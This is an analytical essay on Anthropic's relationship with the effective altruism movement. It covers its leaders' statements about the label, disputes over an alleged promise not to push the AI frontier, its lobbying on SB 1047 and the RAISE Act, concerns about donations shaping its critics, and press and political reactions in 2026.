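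The same defender distinguished wanting to do good, which the Amodeis have always said they do, from belonging to a particular social community. The pledges and the group house dated from when that community was much smaller and quite different. At least one other early signatory of the pledge had since turned against the movement. The defender also thought the post had weak grounds for listing Kanika Bahl, a trustee whose charity GiveWell had funded, since a charity with Catholic donors is not necessarily Catholic.

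These are good reasons not to count every old tie as proof of present belief, but they don't address the narrower complaint. Another user put it well, saying that people may change what they identify with but should not play down what they used to be.

Others argued that a company full of Mormons is different from a company that calls itself a Mormon company, and that Anthropic would be unwise to claim allegiance to any movement. An Anthropic employee writing as RavenclawPrefect, who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. RavenclawPrefect would not have made the quoted remarks and thought they were misleading in isolation, but sympathised with anyone whose past statements a journalist searches for hypocrisy.

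A few users objected that one interview does not show a pattern. People express themselves badly when they speak without preparation, and Wired did not print its questions. Their objection was a fair criticism of the title. Dario Amodei's remark in 2023 had been more open than either of these, so the evidence for a long-running habit of evasion was weak.

#### How well do the two remarks hold up?

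Daniela Amodei said that she was not the expert on effective altruism. Most readers would take this to mean that she knew little about it, which is very hard to believe. She had discussed its ideas with her brother since their student years and given money to the causes it favours, and in 2017 her wedding website described the couple as excited about it. Her statement is true in the narrow sense that other people, including her husband, know more, and one commenter added that marrying an expert does not make anyone an expert.

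Some forum users thought quoting a wedding website was unfair. Others replied that the page was open to anyone, and that the public has a legitimate interest in what the president of a leading AI company thinks of EA. The 2022 interview, which she gave for publication, shows her familiarity with EA's ideas almost as well.

Her statement that she did not identify with the terminology may well be true, and only she can know. Calling it "outdated" is an opinion, though a strange one for Anthropic's president to hold in March 2025, when the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of the company's trustees and the movement was still running conferences under that name. The Economist made effective altruism its cover story in October 2026. She may have meant that the movement she knew in her twenties no longer exists, and some former members would agree. A reader unfamiliar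 with the movement would more likely conclude that it had faded away.

Askell's remark is literally true as far as anyone can tell, because "theme" is vague. If it means an official doctrine, Anthropic does not have one. According to the post, the remark made Anthropic sound like Google, where someone might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. RavenclawPrefect's description of the company suggests that this impression is wrong. There is little sign that Askell was hiding a personal tie, since Askell's website prominently mentions the Giving What We Can pledge.

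### The comparison with politics

In a later press profile of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei compared the company's relationship with effective altruism to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. According to the profile, the company had deep roots in the movement, but the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the label, which had become "a lightning rod" after Bankman-Fried's fraud.

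Forum users disagreed about whether anything had changed. Some thought her answer was warmer, since she accepted the ideas and distanced herself only from the community. Others thought she had stated the same position in better words. One user thought people had laughed at the Wired remarks too much for Anthropic to keep repeating them, but also considered the new version more accurate.

It is more accurate because it includes the overlap in beliefs. A reader would conclude that Anthropic's leaders agree with effective altruists about some things but do not belong to their movement. That is a defensible summary of what she and her brother have said about themselves.

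The analogy works less well for affiliation. Political parties have members, so a person can hold conservative views without joining a conservative party. Effective altruism has no membership list, so almost anyone in it could truthfully deny being a member. The nearest equivalents to membership are signing the pledge and working for an EA organisation. Dario Amodei has signed the pledge and advised Open Philanthropy. The comparison also covers only beliefs, so it leaves out the early investors, the trustees and Karnofsky's job.

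### What the New York Times found in November 2026

The New York Times published an investigation of Dario Amodei's past on 5 November 2026, two weeks before the stock market listing. It traced his involvement with the movement's ideas to 2008, when he became active on GiveWell's email lists and forums.

Shultz describes a 2010 guest post, found by the Times on GiveWell's blog, in which Amodei was deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group that fought tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated children in Africa. He at first leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's, but according to the Times he later changed his mind. Shultz finds it alienating to put numbers on lives. Effective altruists would recognise this as their ordinary method, in which a donor states how much each outcome matters, estimates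 how much of it the money will buy, and compares the results.

The post is stronger evidence of how he thought than of whether he belonged to the movement. He wrote it more than a year before anyone coined the name "effective altruism", so he could have held the ideas all along without ever adopting the label, which fits what he said in 2023. The post also makes "sympathetic" look like an understatement, because he was applying the method to his own money before the movement had a name.

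According to Shultz, the investigation also found that other Anthropic founders were keen on the movement's ideas while they shared a home in San Francisco. This adds to the evidence that interest extended beyond the Amodeis, though interest is a weaker tie than working for the movement or taking its pledge.

An article in the same newspaper on 18 November is relevant to Askell's remark. The writer Jasmine Sun talked to dozens of Anthropic employees and reported that their most common conversation about the listing was where to donate their shares. Few companies have a workforce that reacts to a windfall this way, though plenty of people give to charity without being effective altruists. Some of the employees have suggested that EA organisations will receive part of the money.

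### Why keep away from the label?

The leaders' explanations are brief. Daniela Amodei has said that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", that it seems dated to her, and that sharing some ideas is different from being affiliated. The leaders do not mention FTX, customers or investors in any of the quoted remarks.

Others have inferred that Anthropic distanced itself deliberately. The March 2025 post attributes the distance to "a communications decision", made because some circles dislike EA. Shultz thinks the Amodeis were smart to keep their distance after Bankman-Fried, but also that they are "full of it". The timing gives this reading some support, since Daniela Amodei spoke much more freely in 2022 than in 2025. But no public document or insider's account shows that anyone at Anthropic decided on such a policy.

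Another EA Forum post offered a explanation involving less calculation for why many people had begun to call themselves "EA-adjacent" while keeping the movement's beliefs and often working on its causes. The post attributed this to the trauma of FTX. It argued that these people felt they should have prevented the fraud and assumed that outsiders held them responsible, though they could have done nothing about it. They overestimated the blame because EA was the centre of their own world. According to the post, most of them were not being deliberately deceptive but had picked up a habit of becoming guarded when asked about EA in public. It also criticised the answer "I don't do labels", because a speaker can always say how far a label fits.

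Readers of that post suggested other causes. Some had lost trust in the movement's leaders. Others agreed with one part of EA and did not want strangers to associate them with the rest. Several people in Britain had avoided the label before 2020, so FTX's collapse cannot explain their choice. One commenter thought effective altruists had moved closer to political power and now had tactical reasons to hide their views.

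The suggestion that fits Anthropic best is that effective altruists disagree about whether anyone should try to build AI that exceeds human abilities, which Anthropic has committed itself to doing. RavenclawPrefect noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with EA. Even without FTX's collapse, Anthropic's leaders could therefore have had a sincere reason to refuse the effective altruist label.

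## Does Anthropic serve the movement's aims or capture it?

Most effective altruists who argue about Anthropic agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a company run by people who share that fear makes that catastrophe less likely. Supporters think Anthropic does the movement's work from inside the industry. Opponents think it has used the movement's money, recruits and reputation to build what the movement wanted to prevent. Critics outside the movement, including allies of President Trump, say that effective altruists have captured the company and use it to steer government policy.

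### The case that Anthropic serves the movement

Supporters assume that other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic exists. Anthropic set out the rest of the argument in a March 2023 essay, where it argued that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable of the day, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off", because the same research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

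Supporters also expect a successful company to influence its rivals. In 2024 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, said the plan was to write commitments that would keep the company from contributing to a catastrophe, then build models only within them. Dario Amodei hoped that the Responsible Scaling Policy would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to binding laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that a company that holds back alone lets less careful ones get ahead. That may be true, but the change also gives rivals a weaker policy to copy.

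Anthropic's leaders can also reach governments in a way that few charities can. Amodei was among 1,134 employees of AI companies who signed a public statement on 28 July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total the next day. Supporters also point to the money that Anthropic's staff and founders have promised to charity.

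Several people with long EA careers have accepted this case and joined the company. Karnofsky has defended it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that also recommends jobs at Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described making the same move, after about seven years at the movement's largest funder, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. A member of Anthropic's alignment team wrote on LessWrong that even non-safety jobs at the company are a great way to contribute to AI safety, and that most people the employee talks to think the world would be worse off without Anthropic. The employee also keeps a written list of things Anthropic could do that would lead them to resign. Readers complained that the employee was in effect asking them to defer to an insider's judgement.

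Jacob Coxon reached the opposite conclusion after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is fairly low, a careful company at the frontier sets a good example, and does little harm by speeding up AI development. If disaster is likely unless everyone stops, another strong competitor makes stopping harder, however good its research. One LessWrong user who had moved from the second view to the first was "grudgingly impressed" with Anthropic's leaders for reaching it earlier.

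### The 2023 call for answers

Effective altruists accused Anthropic of joining the AI race long before it was worth a trillion dollars. In early 2023, around the time Google invested in the company, an EA Forum user called sergia urged readers to demand an explanation. Sergia compared Anthropic to Bankman-Fried's businesses, writing that in both cases a community had helped build something that then grew large, made controversial decisions alone and kept using the community's name. Sergia also likened racing to build AI in order to make it safe to developing a deadly disease as fast as possible in order to be safe from it.

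The post was angry and offered little evidence. When a reader asked why the author believed Anthropic had joined a race, the author cited mostly personal experience. But the commenters raised points that are still relevant. One wanted Anthropic to publish its bylaws and the names of its directors and shareholders, much of which became public only with the 2026 prospectus. Another found it hard to judge whether Anthropic was good or bad for safety, and was annoyed that the movement did not make this uncertainty clearer to newcomers. A third argued that effective altruists would never seriously oppose AI companies because they depended on technology billionaires for money and status.

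### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A much longer attack, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in November 2025, called Anthropic untrustworthy and accused its leaders of breaking a promise to early investors and recruits. According to the post, the promise was that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release one only after a competitor had released something equally capable, so that it gave nobody a reason to hurry.

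Public statements support part of this. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than those of other organisations. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had begun releasing it only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

The evidence for an actual promise comes from private conversations. Moskovitz talked to Amodei and came away believing Anthropic had made a commitment. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would release only "second-best models". The author added that Nishad Singh, the former FTX executive, had formed the same impression, but gave no public source for this. Anthropic employees later told another LessWrong user that staying behind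 had been a general priority at the time, but never an explicit policy. The author also withdrew a supposed quotation from an employee, which turned out to be someone else's recollection.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that it beat its peers on most common tests and pushed the boundaries of AI capabilities. If Anthropic had promised not to push those boundaries, it broke that promise. Defenders replied that the claim was advertising, and that a slightly better score on selected tests a year after OpenAI's GPT-4 hardly sped up the race. That is a reasonable point about the harm done in 2024, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic has routinely released frontier models since then.

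Amodei probably said something that sounded like a commitment, since several well-informed listeners are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. He may have only been describing current plans, or he may have changed his mind. One commenter thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but still concluded that its leaders were either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. Anthropic could have settled much of this in 2024 by publicly explaining that its approach had changed and why.

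### The charges about lobbying

The November 2025 post also accused Anthropic of lobbying against the kind of rules it claimed to want. In 2023 Dario Amodei asked the US Senate to require testing and audits while companies train their models. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over inadequate ones. Anthropic asked the legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to penalise companies only when a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law.

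By the author's count, legislators fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then sent the governor a mildly favourable letter but did not formally support the bill, and he vetoed it. The author, citing unnamed sources, alleged that Anthropic's leaders had tried to defeat the bill and softened their position only because their staff objected. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called one set of Anthropic's proposed amendments "a cynical procedural move". A defender on LessWrong denied that the company had tried to defeat the bill and said it wanted to turn a strong bill that had no chance of passing into a weaker one that might pass.

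An easier charge to check concerns Jack Clark's warning that New York's RAISE Act could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and so endanger smaller companies. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so it could have applied to hardly any company that most people would call small.

Amodei later cited the RAISE Act as an example of where regulation should begin. In his January 2026 essay, he argued that transparency laws should come first, to give legislators the evidence to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" because governments move slowly and he himself expected powerful AI within a year or two.

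According to the November 2025 post, Anthropic's changes of mind always went towards less caution, as one would expect if its mission had been captured. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment three months later, which fits that pattern. Amodei's signing of the July 2026 statement doesn't fit it, because one of the post's specific complaints was that Anthropic would not publicly call for a slowdown.

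### Is a company the kind of thing one can trust?

Some readers objected to the word "untrustworthy". One called it a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. This reader argued that a company's executives, staff, directors and investors influence different decisions, so it makes more sense to ask which of them will do what, but still thought that many employees took the leadership at its word too readily. Another, who held about two thirds of their wealth in OpenAI shares, said the author should have named a standard and compared Anthropic with other companies.

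The reply was that companies make promises and people rely on them. Financial auditors go out of business if clients stop believing them, so outsiders can reasonably ask whether a firm keeps its word. This seems right, and the author was writing mainly about particular leaders anyway. But a broken commitment does not prove bad faith. Another commenter thought a conspiracy to deceive the staff was very unlikely, since so many of them had already left OpenAI in protest. That commenter worried more about well-meaning leaders who believe whatever suits the company or report events selectively without realizing it.

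### Could donations silence Anthropic's critics?

The newest argument for capture concerns donations. In the spring of 2026, an EA Forum user described how the money might circulate. Because the movement made AI safety a priority, its members took jobs at AI companies, and some became rich. They will now give to EA organisations, including groups that evaluate and criticise AI companies. The user compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but they will find it harder to report that a drug doesn't work.

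This can happen without any donor threatening anyone. Employees will give to groups whose work seems sensible to them, and few people who chose to work at Anthropic will think it sensible to campaign for shutting it down. The author listed factors that could weaken the effect, such as government funding and older foundations with no stake in AI.

The author predicted that within five years Anthropic shares would supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. It is too early to test either prediction, because most employees cannot give away their shares until spring 2027. Even then the first prediction will be hard to check, since donors can make anonymous grants through donor-advised funds.

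Organisations with ties to Anthropic's early backers have so far continued to criticise the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Tegmark signed, although Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded his institute. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, also signed. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

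*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, another past recipient of Open Philanthropy grants, organised the statement. In its own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center described its role more modestly, saying it had "joined" the coalition. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has also criticised Amodei.

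Past grants from Anthropic's backers did not stop recipients from criticising the company in these cases. The cases are weaker evidence about groups hoping for a large gift from its employees next year. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an organisation had softened its criticism.

METR's refusal to take money from AI companies or their executives is the clearest safeguard. The usual alternative is disclosure, as when Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017 and disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to the Amodeis. Disclosure helps readers judge a grantmaker's decision, but it does not make a charity less dependent on its donors.

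### Has the movement captured the company?

Trump's allies think the influence runs the other way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, says that EA-linked organisations form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. In September 2026 a memo making a similar case circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare. The adviser also listed both Amodeis among the people who built the movement's network and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

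The pledges, the group house and Karnofsky's marriage show that Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are real. But Dario Amodei was an early supporter of the movement and advised it, rather than founding it. Curi and Caputo noted that the adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly connecting any of them to Amodei.

Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) made a more careful argument about money. It predicted that the stock market listings of AI companies would free well over $100 billion for philanthropy, and that the new donors would probably turn to a small group of EA-aligned grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which would become very powerful very quickly. This is plausible, since Coefficient has spent a year preparing for such donors. The first large gifts in 2027 will begin to test the prediction.

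Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047 did not follow what EA-linked safety groups wanted, which is evidence that effective altruists do not control the company. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Anthropic declined to support it. Two years later the same organisation was telling investors that Anthropic was unsafe.

Worry about AI also extends beyond effective altruism, though the charge implies that it comes mainly from that movement. Of the 1,134 people who first signed the July statement, 601 worked for companies other than Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development, and that AI safety had become a bipartisan concern in Congress. Steven Pinker and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart put their names to the attack on Anthropic. Sacks and the memo's author have a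 point about history. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an EA conference in October, credited the movement's pioneers with getting anyone to take the issue seriously. Effective altruists also work at OpenAI and other companies, so some of the concern there has the same origin.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered the critics in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) by saying that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely, and that the movement could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety, because global health has received much more of the money for many years. His past service as an Anthropic trustee makes him an awkward person to argue this, but the point about money does not depend on his word. GiveWell's donors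 alone have given $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) adds that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

### What the press made of it in 2026

By the autumn, both the movement's enemies and its admirers described it as powerful. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, reported that The Economist's October cover called it "this century's biggest idea". He was replying to a post in which the US Department of War said it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". He also cited the magazine for the finding that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support them, though people who chose to learn about it may have been more sympathetic to begin with.

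Critics on the left shared the White House's hostility for different reasons. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its listing would send billions of dollars to a dangerous cult. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. One example was Manifund, an EA fundraising body that hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Alameda. Robinson's figures on global health are evidence against this claim for the movement as a whole, but it fits AI safety better, where donors, grantmakers and researchers often know one another.

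Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding their wealth. This may be true of some donors, but it doesn't explain Dario Amodei well, because he was interested in comparing charities long before he became wealthy.

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, a December essay for Fortune, Scharpf (2026) made two complaints. The first was about who deserves credit, since development economists were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement existed, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2019. Scharpf is right about the history, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic does good.

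Her second complaint was that promising to give away billions does not excuse earning them recklessly. She credited Anthropic with refusing Pentagon demands to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but pointed to more than 90 pages of risk warnings in its prospectus, including warnings of "catastrophic or existential" risks. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so the length of the section is weak evidence of recklessness. But the donations do not answer her objection, because buying malaria nets with Anthropic shares would not make its models safer.
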